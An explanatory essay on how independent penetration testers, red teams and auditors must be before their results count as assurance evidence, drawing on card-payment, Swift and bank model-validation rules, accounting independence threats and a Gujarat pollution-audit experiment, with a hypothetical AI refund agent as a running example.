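# Independence requirements for adversarial testing used as assurance evidence

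## Adversarial tests, assurance and the parties involved

Adversarial testing is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Banks do this to their payment systems, software companies to their products and AI developers to their models. The people who run the system use the results to fix those weaknesses. Organisations also show the results to auditors, regulators and customers as evidence that the system is safe. It then matters who the testers were, who paid them and who could have put pressure on them. Independence requirements are the rules on how separate testers must be from the people who build and run a system before others should accept their results as evidence.

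Finance has had written rules of this kind for years, but the question is newer to AI developers, the companies that train AI models. When a developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks were found.

### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

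A vulnerability scan is the lightest kind of test. An automated tool checks a set of machines for publicly known weaknesses and lists them by severity, without anyone trying to break in. In a penetration test, a tester works within an agreed scope, mostly by hand, to exploit weaknesses and see how far into the system they lead. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for card payments, compares scanning to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and penetration testing to trying to pick the lock (*Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors*, 2024).

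A scan takes seconds or minutes per machine, while a penetration test can take days or weeks, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015). The client pays more for a penetration test to learn whether an attacker could exploit the known software flaws that a scan finds. Most penetration tests, as NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) defines them, involve looking for combinations of weaknesses. For example, a guessable password on a forgotten server and an old file of login details may each be harmless until the tester uses the password to reach the file.

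Testers may start with full knowledge of the system (a white-box test), some knowledge (grey-box) or none (black-box). The PCI Security Standards Council sees little value in black-box tests for its own purposes, since the tester may need extra time and money to find out what the client could have explained at the start.

In a red-team exercise, the testers imitate a realistic attacker with a specific goal, such as moving money out of a bank, and choose their own route to it. Often the people defending the system do not know that the exercise is under way. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes a similar practice called covert testing, which is done with senior management's permission but without the IT staff's knowledge. It lets management see how the organisation behaves on an ordinary day, when nobody is on alert. However, covert testers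 normally get in through the most rudimentary flaws, usually stop at an agreed point, and leave many other flaws undiscovered. A red-team exercise can therefore show how much damage an intruder could do and whether anyone would notice, but it is a poor way to compile a list of everything that needs fixing.

For AI systems, "red team" has a looser meaning. The testers search for inputs or situations that make the system behave harmfully, such as a form of words that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. The practice is also less settled. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, pointed out that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell of a weakness and when, whereas researchers who find flaws in AI models improvise. Rumman Chowdhury,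 who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, added that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to determine what went wrong and why. The same message can fail as an attack on one attempt and succeed on the next. "We red-teamed it" could therefore describe an afternoon of trying prompts or several months of specialist work, so a reader has to look at what the testers did.

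### What a clean report means

Adversarial testing can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there is none, because testers try only a sample of the possible attacks. A clean report, meaning one in which the testers state that they found no serious weakness, applies only to that sample. NIST gives two reasons why the sample is usually less demanding than a real attack. Testers are short of time, while attackers can take as long as they like. Organisations also tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt their own systems, while attackers have no such concern.

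If an AI system misbehaves in response to one in every thousand hostile messages, a tester who sends it 500 picked at random has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure (0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times). To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester would need to send roughly 3,000 messages. Even this calculation overstates how much the test shows about real attacks, because attackers don't pick messages at random. They vary a message until it works and then use it repeatedly.

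A clean result also depends on the severity threshold and the date of the test. Under the card industry's scheme, a scan passes if it reports no weakness of medium or high severity, so low-severity ones may remain. A system that passes can also become vulnerable within days, even if nobody changes it. The PCI Security Standards Council cites figures from the security company Qualys for 2023, which show that attackers exploited a quarter of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure and another half within 19 days. The government of New South Wales therefore tells its agencies, in Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, to run penetration tests before and after a service goes live and again after any significant change.

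The value of a test as evidence also depends on the tester's skill. Turner, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that testers without experience of industrial control systems could miss weaknesses specific to those systems. The NCSC elsewhere compares a penetration test to a health check at the doctor's. The comparison seems about right, because a normal blood pressure reading is useful but doesn't prove that the patient is well. Someone who receives a clean report cannot tell from the result alone whether the system was strong or the testers were hurried, inexpert or reluctant to find anything. They need some other reason for confidence, and they usually turn to someone whose job is to judge the evidence.

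### Who is responsible, who examines and who relies

Assurance is a conclusion, given by someone other than the party responsible for a system, that is meant to raise the confidence of people who rely on that party's claim. Accountants have worked out the vocabulary in most detail. Their international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts is ISAE 3000, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. For a computer system, this is the system owner, meaning the people who build it, run it or are answerable for it. The practitioner (in everyday speech, the auditor) examines the evidence and states a conclusion. The intended users make decisions based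 on that conclusion.

The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or one of the users. The responsible party can be a user but cannot be the only one, because assurance is meant to give confidence to others. The responsible party may choose and pay the practitioner, which is known as auditee-pays. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. Users can also be inside the company, as when senior managers commission assurance over a part of the business that more junior managers run.

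Practitioners can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to state an opinion directly. For limited assurance, they do less work and state the conclusion negatively, saying that, on the evidence they obtained, "nothing has come to our attention" that suggests the claim is wrong. This sounds much like a clean test report, but the practitioner has planned the work to reach a meaningful level of confidence and is responsible for the conclusion. If the evidence is insufficient even for a qualified conclusion, the practitioner has to decline to give one or withdraw, whereas a penetration tester who runs out of time just reports what they tried.

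### The tester and the auditor

The standard vocabulary, set out in *Conformity assessment* (2020) by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes testing from auditing, which people often confuse because both involve looking for faults and writing reports. Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. Auditing means gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the thing fulfils requirements set beforehand. A tester reports which attacks the team launched and what happened, and an auditor uses this and other evidence to conclude whether the system meets a stated requirement. Without a stated requirement, an auditor cannot reach such a conclusion, however thorough the red-team report is.

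ISAE 3000 has the same split, with a "measurer or evaluator" doing the tester's job. This is often the responsible party itself, as when a company measures and reports its own performance, then hires a practitioner to examine the report. In other engagements the practitioner also does the measuring, or brings in a specialist to help, but the practitioner alone is still responsible for the conclusion. In the card industry, internal or external testers similarly attack the system, and assessors review the final test report. The US telecommunications agency NTIA suggests a similar approach for AI in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), where a company's internal assessments could be one of the main things independent evaluators check, to the extent that the company lets them see the assessments.

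The question of independence applies separately to the tester and to whoever draws a conclusion from the test, and the answers can differ. A vendor's own employees may run a test that an unconnected audit firm then evaluates, subject to its professional standards on using other people's tests. Or the vendor may hire an outside testing firm but have its own sales staff conclude that the product is safe, in which case the tester is independent but nobody has given assurance.

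### First, second and third party

Another set of labels sorts examiners of both kinds by their relation to what they examine. According to NIST, the first party is generally the supplier, the second party is generally the purchaser or user, and the third party is an independent body with no interest in the dealings between them. A software company that attacks its own product is doing first-party testing, and a bank that attacks the same product before buying it is doing second-party testing.

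ISO/IEC classify even an outside consultant's work as first-party when the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. They define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and distinguish it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A tester can have either quality without the other, as with an impartial employee or a biased independent firm.

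These labels are used inconsistently in debates about AI. A policy framework from three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which is among the comments NTIA quotes, uses "second-party" for vendors under contract to the developer. At a workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI included the outside red-teamers the company recruits in third-party evaluation. Under the ISO/IEC definition, their work would be first-party if OpenAI controlled it. The same contractor could therefore be given all three labels, so the phrase "third-party red-teaming" needs careful reading until one knows who directed the testers.

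### The three lines of defence

Large organisations also separate roles internally, which banks describe with a model called the three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), the first line is the business itself, whose staff take risks in their daily work and have to manage them. The second line is the risk management and compliance staff, who monitor those risks independently of the first line. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance that the whole arrangement works. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) restated the model in its *Statements of Position* in July 2026, and also places internal audit in an independent third line. All three lines belong to one organisation, so under the ISO/IEC definitions they all do first-party work, however well they are separated.

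It isn't obvious where an internal red team belongs. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, notes that information security staff do first-line work when they design and operate controls, and second-line work when they advise and challenge others. A red team inside the department that runs the defences is testing its colleagues' work and perhaps its own. A team that reports to the head of risk is somewhat more independent. Internal auditors can also use the red team's results without joining it. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) argues that independence from management does not require isolation, and the institute's standards tell the head of internal audit to consider relying on the work of other assurance providers.

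AI developers have been slower to build this structure. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for giving them a third line, but warned that senior management can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still described assurance at these companies as largely confined to narrow technical domains.

### A bank and a refund agent

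Suppose a vendor sells a bank an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. The agent answers customers' queries about their payments and can issue refunds. As proof that it is safe, the vendor provides its own red-team report. The vendor's staff tried to trick the agent into refunding the wrong people and revealing other customers' payments, and they found no serious weakness. This is a first-party test, because the vendor is the responsible party and its employees are the testers. The bank is the user who would rely on the result, and its auditor, its supervisor and the customers whose money the agent can move also have a stake in it. Nobody has taken the practitioner's role. Should the bank accept the report as evidence that the agent is safe? If not, does it need different testers, someone independent to check the existing testers' work, or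 both?

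## What independence adds to a test result

The vendor's clean report on the refund agent could mean that the agent is sound, that the vendor's staff missed a flaw, or that they found one and left it out, perhaps after persuading themselves that it was minor. Independence mainly addresses the last possibility, because it gives the bank a reason to think that the testers would have reported a flaw if they had found one. It doesn't make testers better at finding flaws, and outsiders may be worse at it if they see less of the system.

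A tester is independent of a system and its owner when nobody with a stake in the result can control the test or the report, and when the tester has no money, career or earlier work at stake in the findings. NIST's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team* similarly requires penetration testers to have no actual or perceived conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the system they attack. NIST expects such testers for high-impact systems. More generally, a risk assessment should guide how much independence testers need, according to the copy of NIST's controls at Open Security Architecture.

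People often use "independent" as general praise, but independence is a fact about the tester's position and doesn't guarantee competence, access, objectivity or honesty. Competence is skill at finding flaws. Access is what the owner lets the tester see and use, such as source code, privileged accounts and enough time. Objectivity means weighing the findings without bias, and honesty means reporting what one believes. A student who has never attacked an AI agent can be fully independent of the vendor and find nothing. An outside specialist who gets two days and a chat window is independent and competent but can't see most of the system. The engineer who built the refund agent has full access and may be honest, but after months of work on its safeguards may mistake a worrying result for a fluke. The bank would therefore have reason to doubt even an honest report from the engineer.

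### Five threats to a tester's judgement

Accountants have thought hardest about how a person's position can distort their judgement. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces the profession's international ethics code, which requires accountants to be independent whenever they give assurance. The code sorts the dangers into five categories of "threat", and each has a counterpart in testing:

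- Self-interest: a financial or other interest improperly influences the person's judgement or behaviour. For example, a testing firm earns a third of its revenue from the vendor and expects next year's contract to depend on this year's report.
- Self-review: people fail to evaluate properly some earlier work or judgement, their own or a colleague's, on which they now rely. The engineer who wrote the agent's refund limits tests whether an attacker can get round them.
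- Advocacy: the person promotes a client's or employer's position so strongly that their objectivity suffers. A red-team leader who has been telling customers that the agent is safe then writes the report on its safety.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the person too sympathetic. On a sixth annual visit, a tester accepts the security staff's word that an old weakness is harmless.
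- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the person from acting objectively. A product manager tells the internal red team that a serious finding would delay the launch, and that senior management would remember who caused the delay.

One situation can create several threats. An employee who tests a colleague's work has a salary at stake, friends on the other team and perhaps a manager who wants a particular answer. Hiring an outside firm that had no part in building the agent removes the self-review threat, but the self-interest threat remains if the vendor chooses and pays that firm, as AI developers sometimes do with their outside evaluators.

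Pointing out a threat does not mean accusing anyone of bias. Under the code, accountants are expected to judge whether each threat is at an acceptable level and, if it isn't, to remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard, or decline or end the work. The vendor could remove the engineer's self-review threat by having another tester test the refund limits. It could reduce the testing firm's self-interest threat by having a second firm review the report. In some cases no safeguard is enough, and the only remedy is to decline the work.

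### Independence of mind and in appearance

The code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without yielding to influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that someone's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This imaginary third party need not be an accountant, but knows enough to understand the work and weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or should know.

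A tester's actual independence can differ from their apparent independence. A tester whose spouse owns shares in the vendor might still attack the refund agent as hard as they can, but a bank that learned of the shares would be right to discount a clean report. Another tester with no visible tie to the vendor looks independent, but may not be if they privately hope for a job there.

The bank has to rely mostly on the appearance of independence. Nobody outside can inspect a tester's state of mind, and testers may misjudge their own because, according to the code, bias can be unconscious. The bank can, however, check contracts, reporting lines, shareholdings and who has the power to dismiss whom.

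### A small model of a clean report

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a tester's ability and candour combine. Its two main components come from accounting research. In 1981, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng list this as one of the two most cited definitions in *Measuring Audit Quality*.

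Suppose that a serious flaw exists with probability p. If it exists, the tester finds it with probability d and, having found it, reports it with probability r. Testers never report a flaw that isn't there. A sound system, which has probability 1 − p, always gets a clean report. A flawed system also gets one if the tester misses the flaw or keeps quiet about it, and the probability of having a flawed system with a clean report is p(1 − dr). After a clean report, the chance that the system has a flaw is therefore:

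p(1 − dr) / (p(1 − dr) + 1 − p)

Let p be 0.4, so that 400 out of every 1,000 systems have a serious flaw. The table compares three testers.

| Tester | d | r | Flawed systems with a clean report, per 1,000 tested | All clean reports, per 1,000 tested | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with little access | 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 800 | 0.25 |
| Insider | 0.95 | 0.7 | 134 | 734 | 0.18 |
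| Outsider with full access | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 620 | 0.03 |

The insider's clean report is better evidence than that of the outsider with little access, even though the insider conceals three in ten of the flaws they find. External testing is therefore not always more reliable. The insider's report is weaker evidence only when r, the share of discovered flaws they report, drops below about 0.53, because 0.95 × 0.53 is roughly the 0.5 that the outsider achieves.

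Access and candour multiply, so a shortage of one limits the benefit of the other. Raising r from 0.7 to 1 lowers the chance from 0.30 to 0.25 for a tester with little access, but from 0.18 to 0.03 for one with full access. Better detection alone would barely improve on that 0.18, since an insider who found every flaw but reported only 70% of them would still leave a chance of 0.17. A bank that insists on an outside tester but doesn't ask what the tester could see therefore gains little assurance.

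The bank can learn a fair amount about d by asking who the testers were, how long they had and what they could access. It can't observe r, because it has no comparable way to learn which findings were left out of the report. If the insider's r could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, the chance of a flaw after a clean report could be anywhere from 0.32 down to 0.03. Evidence of independence narrows that range, because testers with no stake in the result have little reason to withhold findings.

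This discount does not apply when testers report a flaw against their own interest. If the vendor's red team reports that it tricked the agent into refunding the wrong customer, the bank can believe it, since the staff had reason to leave it out. In the model, r drops out because every reported flaw is real. (Testers who earn a bounty for each finding may exaggerate.) But the vendor will usually add that its engineers have since fixed the flaw. That claim favours the vendor, so the bank needs as much support for it as for a clean report.

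### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is scope. The owner usually has a say in which parts of the system the testers may attack. If the flaw is in the connection to the payment system and the contract covers only the chat window, then d is zero for that flaw, no matter how able and candid the testers are, and even if everything in their report is true.

Owners can also choose among testers. Suppose the vendor hires three fully candid outsiders with little access, each with a separate 50% chance of finding the flaw. The vendor shows the bank one clean report if it gets any and hides the rest. If the system is flawed, the vendor will have a clean report to show 87.5% of the time. Reading that report lowers the bank's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 0.40 to 0.37, even though none of the testers has done anything wrong. An owner who keeps rehiring whichever firm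 finds least will get a similar result over several years. The value of a clean report therefore depends on who picks the testers and who decides which reports to release, as well as on how the testers behave.

The model also treats d and r as separate, but a tester who would rather not find a flaw can stop looking early and then have nothing to conceal. It holds p fixed, although an owner who expects a candid test has a reason to fix flaws beforehand. Only evidence can settle how people respond to a change in the testers' incentives, and the best evidence comes from a field far from computing.

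### The Gujarat experiment

In the 1990s the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered polluting factories to undergo private audits in addition to routine government inspections. The auditors measured emissions and reported them to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the later study, nobody involved felt the system was working.

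Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned plants in Ahmedabad and Surat either to stay in the old system or to enter a new one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the researchers' own research centre, compares the two systems. In the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. A second team rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' work on site, whereas previously nobody had verified the reports. Auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

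A year after the new system began, the researchers arranged for fresh readings at all the plants in both groups and compared them with the auditors' figures to see who was telling the truth. This part of the study is unusual because, as J-PAL notes, outsiders generally can't observe whether an auditor's report is truthful. The bank has the same problem with r.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The plants' emissions also fell by 28%, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Auditors have no power to clean up a factory, so the fall in emissions must have come from the plants' response to more truthful reports. In the model's terms, more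 honest auditing lowered p as well as raising r.

### How much of the effect belongs to independence

One group of plants got all the changes and the other got none, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the changes and can't separate the effect of each. Only two of them, random assignment and the common pool, were about independence in the strict sense. They took away the plant's power to choose, reward or drop its auditor. Rechecks would discourage false readings even from an auditor whom the plant still paid, because the auditor might get caught. The accuracy bonus gave auditors a stake in the result, but it rewarded them for accurate readings.

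The fixed fee may also have paid for better work. Hardik Shah, an official at the regulator and one of the study's investigators, said that under the old system auditors received barely enough to measure and report pollution properly. Some of the improvement could therefore be in d.

Lack of skill was probably not the main problem. Unskilled auditors would have made errors in both directions, and their readings would be unlikely to bunch just under the legal limit. The auditors were evidently reporting the readings their clients needed, and the obvious explanation is that the clients chose and paid them. The experiment doesn't show whether independence alone would have fixed this, so it is safest to read the 80% as the effect of independence backed by checking.

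Governments have since adopted only part of the package. Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but as of 2019 it had not started the on-site rechecks. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also allocate auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules will also need pooled fees and repeat audits. The 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for either scheme without the missing parts.

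Some evidence on the separate parts comes from audits of working conditions in factories that supply large brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, comparing each factory with itself over time. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and also when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. Both patterns are what we would expect from the familiarity and self-interest threats. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so competence mattered separately.

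The study was observational, so a lower violation count could mean that the factory was better. But the brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record of violations did not drive the decision, which makes that explanation less likely. The study supports the view that who pays matters even without the other Gujarat changes, but it doesn't show how much of the 80% is due to payment.

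### From pollution readings to adversarial tests

A second team can measure an emission level again, and a large gap between the two readings exposes the first auditor. But an adversarial test is a search, so if a second red team finds a flaw that the first did not report, the first team may have either hidden it or missed it. A closer equivalent to the Gujarat rechecks would be to plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the testers report. This wouldn't show whether they missed or hid the rest, but it would estimate the chance that they both find and report a flaw, which is all that the formula for a clean report uses. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, and the testers would have to be unable to tell which flaws were planted.

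Random assignment is also harder to copy, because it suits work that any qualified auditor can do about equally well, and testers vary a great deal in what they know. A specialist in payment networks who is randomly assigned to attack an AI agent may be candid but find very little. Choosing at random only among testers who have shown the relevant skill would partly solve this problem, if there are enough of them.

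Adversarial testing also involves more judgement than reading a pollution gauge. Testers decide which attacks to try, whether a strange response counts as harmful and how severe it is. Auditing carbon offsets may be a closer comparison. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions, and the developers of the projects that generate those credits choose and pay the auditors. According to Giles and Coglianese's *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions in emissions. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports Giles's argument that auditors paid by developers may interpret evidence in their clients' favour, even without consciously deciding to.

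Verra, which runs a registry of these projects, disputes how representative the evidence is. In *Beyond the Headlines*, its reply to a related paper on 95 of the 2,485 projects on its register, Verra points out that the researchers picked projects they already knew had overstated their credits. That is a fair objection to using the 95 to estimate how often auditors fail, but it doesn't explain why auditors approved them.

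Financial audits are the main evidence on the other side. American companies pay their own auditors, yet Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, conclude that the auditors' opinions are highly accurate. They estimate that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements, in which companies correct significant errors in their accounts, is about 0.025% of average annual market value. The US audit regulator has reported a 46% deficiency rate from its inspections, but a deficiency in an auditor's work doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. An older study, *Does Size Matter?* (2000), found that auditors were stricter with larger clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, the larger ones were more likely to get a formal warning that they might not survive. The study attributes this to the auditors' wish to protect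 their reputations.

A report paid for by the client can therefore still be reliable. Its reliability also depends on what the examiner would lose by writing a false one. An auditor has a lot to lose, because the whole market hears about it when a large listed company collapses soon after a clean audit. A testing firm has much less to lose if its reports stay confidential and the customers who read them never learn which flaws it left out.

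The purpose of a test can also affect how candid the same testers are. The plants in Gujarat had no use for an accurate reading, whereas a software company that hires attackers to improve its own defences wants to know its weaknesses and may well rehire the firm that finds them. That incentive weakens once the company plans to show the report to customers, because each serious finding may lose it a sale. The bank should therefore ask whether the vendor's red team knew that customers would read its report, and ask to see the list of findings the engineers worked from as well as the version the sales staff send out.

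## Independence inside one organisation: card payments, interbank messaging and bank models

An employee with full access to a system can give better evidence about it than an outsider who sees little of it, if the employee reports most of what they find. Several sets of financial rules accept evidence from such employees if they have organisational independence, meaning that they neither run the system nor answer to the people who do. The card industry requires this of penetration testers. Swift, which runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, requires it of the people who check its customers' security. Banking supervisors apply a looser version to the people who check banks' statistical models.

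### Penetration tests of card systems

Companies that handle card numbers follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0.1 in June 2024, but others, mainly the card brands and acquirers (the banks that process card payments for shops), decide who has to comply.

Requirement 11.4 of the standard covers penetration testing. It distinguishes internal tests, which start from inside the company's network, from external tests, which start from the internet. Neither term refers to who employs the tester, so a company's own staff can carry out an external test.

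The conditions on the tester are the same in both cases. The requirement, as reproduced on the reference site WithPCI in *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, allows either a "qualified internal resource" or a qualified third party, provided that the tester is organisationally independent. The tester doesn't have to be a Qualified Security Assessor (someone the Council has approved to assess companies against the standard) or an Approved Scanning Vendor (a firm it has approved to run vulnerability scans). *PCI DSS penetration testing*, a guide from the security-testing company Strike, says that this exemption appears seven times in Requirement 11.4 and is the point people most often misread.

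The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines organisational independence as a structure in which whoever assesses an activity has no conflict of interest with whoever carries it out. Its example is an assessor who is organisationally separate from the management of the environment under assessment. A network administrator therefore can't test the network they administer. The definition is harder to apply to a tester who sits in a separate department but gets a bonus if the company passes its card assessment. This arrangement fits the example, but the bonus is a conflict of interest, which the general definition forbids. The definition doesn't list acceptable reporting lines or set rules on pay or shareholdings, so someone has to judge each arrangement.

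The Council's separate *Penetration Testing Guidance* gives a more specific example about outside firms. A firm that is assessing a company against PCI DSS can't also run the penetration test if it helped to install, maintain or support the target systems, so using an outside firm does not by itself make the test independent. The example also implies that a firm with no such history may both run the test and assess the company, although it would be judging its own test. The Council's guidance does not replace or extend the standard, so an assessor still has to decide compliance on the wording of the requirement.

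### How an assessor checks the tester

The assessor reads the scope and results of the latest test, then interviews staff to verify that the tester was qualified and organisationally independent. The Council suggests looking at a tester's certifications, years of experience and the type and scope of past engagements. According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing – What's New in the PCI DSS v4.0*, assessors also ask about methods and tools and try to gauge how well the tester understands them. GuidePoint considers independence the easiest part to establish, because it depends only on whether the tester has any influence over how the systems are configured.

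That may be true of a network administrator, whose access rights are on record, but it is less true of a tester whose manager can soften the report. Interviews are a weak check on this pressure, since the people under pressure are the ones answering. The assessor would learn more from an organisation chart, a list of people with administrator rights and the tester's first draft. Blaze Infosec, another testing firm, advises companies to keep a scope and report that show the tester's independence. CybersecPlus attributes the popularity of outside testers to the independence condition, since companies that use their own staff have to document the separation.

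The card scheme lets many companies fill in a self-assessment questionnaire without an outside assessor, and each company then judges for itself whether its tester was independent. The tester's report can therefore meet the independence condition even though nobody independent has drawn a conclusion from the results. An auditor who wants to use the report must also apply auditing standards.

A company must test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to its infrastructure or applications. Strike points out that the yearly test is a minimum and that a company which releases software every week may make significant changes far more often. A release does not automatically need a new test, because the company must first judge whether the change is significant. Companies must also fix the weaknesses that testers exploit and test again to confirm the repair. Service providers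 that separate their card systems from the rest of their network must test that separation every six months.

In its guidance on the external testing requirement, which WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces, the Council explains that a test that finds nothing usually reflects shortcomings in the tester rather than the strength of the system. It also regards a list of weaknesses to fix as the best outcome of an internal test, which has no pass or fail mark. This approach probably encourages candour as much as the independence condition does. A company can report serious findings and still comply once it has fixed and retested them, so its tester has less reason to hide a flaw than the auditors in Gujarat had, at least if customers won't see the original findings.

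### Swift's yearly assessment

Swift launched its Customer Security Programme after several high-profile attacks on member organisations in 2016, according to Schellman's *A Guide to SWIFT Cybersecurity Assessments*. Swift updates the programme's security controls every year. Each customer must declare by 31 December whether it complies with the mandatory controls, according to the consultancy Protiviti.

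Such a declaration is only the customer's own claim, so Swift requires an independent assessment to support it. One Swift page describes these assessments as "by third parties", but Swift's detailed instructions also allow the customer's own staff to do them. The assessor examines evidence about the controls and concludes whether they meet Swift's requirements, which makes the assessor an auditor in the ISO/IEC sense. Swift's independence rule therefore applies to the person who draws the conclusion, whereas Requirement 11.4's applies to the person who carries out the attack.

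Internal assessors must come from a team independent of the first line of defence, which Swift identifies with the chief information security officer. Suitable teams are typically internal audit, the risk office or a team the customer sets up for the purpose. The lead assessor needs a relevant professional certificate, and the chosen assessor needs experience of assessing security against an industry standard. Swift also advises customers to protect internal assessors from undue influence, for example by giving assessors and control owners separate reporting lines.

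The rule thus separates assessors from the security staff whose work the declaration describes, but not expressly from everyone who helped to prepare the declaration. A risk officer who filled in part of the form belongs to an eligible team, but would be checking their own answers if they assessed it. The list of eligible teams does not prevent this, so the customer has to do so under the general advice about objectivity.

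Commentators differ on the position of the second line. A speaker quoted in The Payments Association's *Staying apace with Swift's customer security programme* says that a self-assessment by the first or second line does not comply, yet Swift accepts assessors from the risk office, which is a second-line team. Both can be true if the risk office may act as a separate assessor but may not simply confirm its own department's declaration. Elevate Consult, which sells these assessments, sets a stricter rule that the assessor must be independent of any first-line or second-line function that runs the controls. The difference matters only where second-line staff run controls, and those staff are then doing first-line work whatever their department is called.

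Swift also offers an optional certificate for internal assessors, and it marks assessments by certified staff in the application that holds customers' declarations. A bank deciding how far to trust another bank's declaration can therefore learn something about the assessor's competence, but it can't see whether the chief information security officer put pressure on the assessor. Elevate Consult reports that some institutions use an outside assessor in years of major change and their own staff in quieter years. The outside assessor would also be less familiar with the people and the controls.

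### Bank models and effective challenge

In banking guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of new mortgage borrowers will default within a year and 3% do, the bank may charge too little for its loans and hold too little capital against losses. Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and finding where it is unreliable.

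Validators examine the model's design, including whether data from years of rising house prices can support predictions about a recession. They also compare its predictions with real outcomes. Before the model goes into use, they have to rely on past data for this, preferably data that the developers did not use to build it. They keep monitoring the model once it is in use, since it may stop working when the bank's customers or the economy change.

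The American guidance that shaped this practice was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011. The Federal Reserve wrote it together with the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), which supervises national banks. Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence:

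- Incentives: validators have more reason to criticise a model when they are separate from its developers and when pay and company culture support criticism. A validator whose bonus rises with mortgage sales has a reason to approve the mortgage model.
- Competence: validators need enough technical knowledge to find the faults. Someone who can't follow the default calculation can only check that the paperwork is complete.
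- Influence: validators need the authority and standing to get problems fixed, with support from senior management.

The card industry's definition of organisational independence includes nothing equivalent to influence, although PCI DSS requires companies to fix what testers exploit. Influence matters in the invented example used earlier, where 400 of every 1,000 systems had a serious flaw and the insider reported 66.5% of them, or 266. If managers fixed only half of those 266, 267 systems would still be flawed, even though the insider was fairly skilled and fairly candid.

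SR 11-7 treated independence as a way to give validators good incentives. Validators were generally expected not to be responsible for developing or using the model, and not to have a stake in its approval. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but banks and supervisors were expected to judge it by validators' actions and the results. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party critically reviewed that work and did further work of its own.

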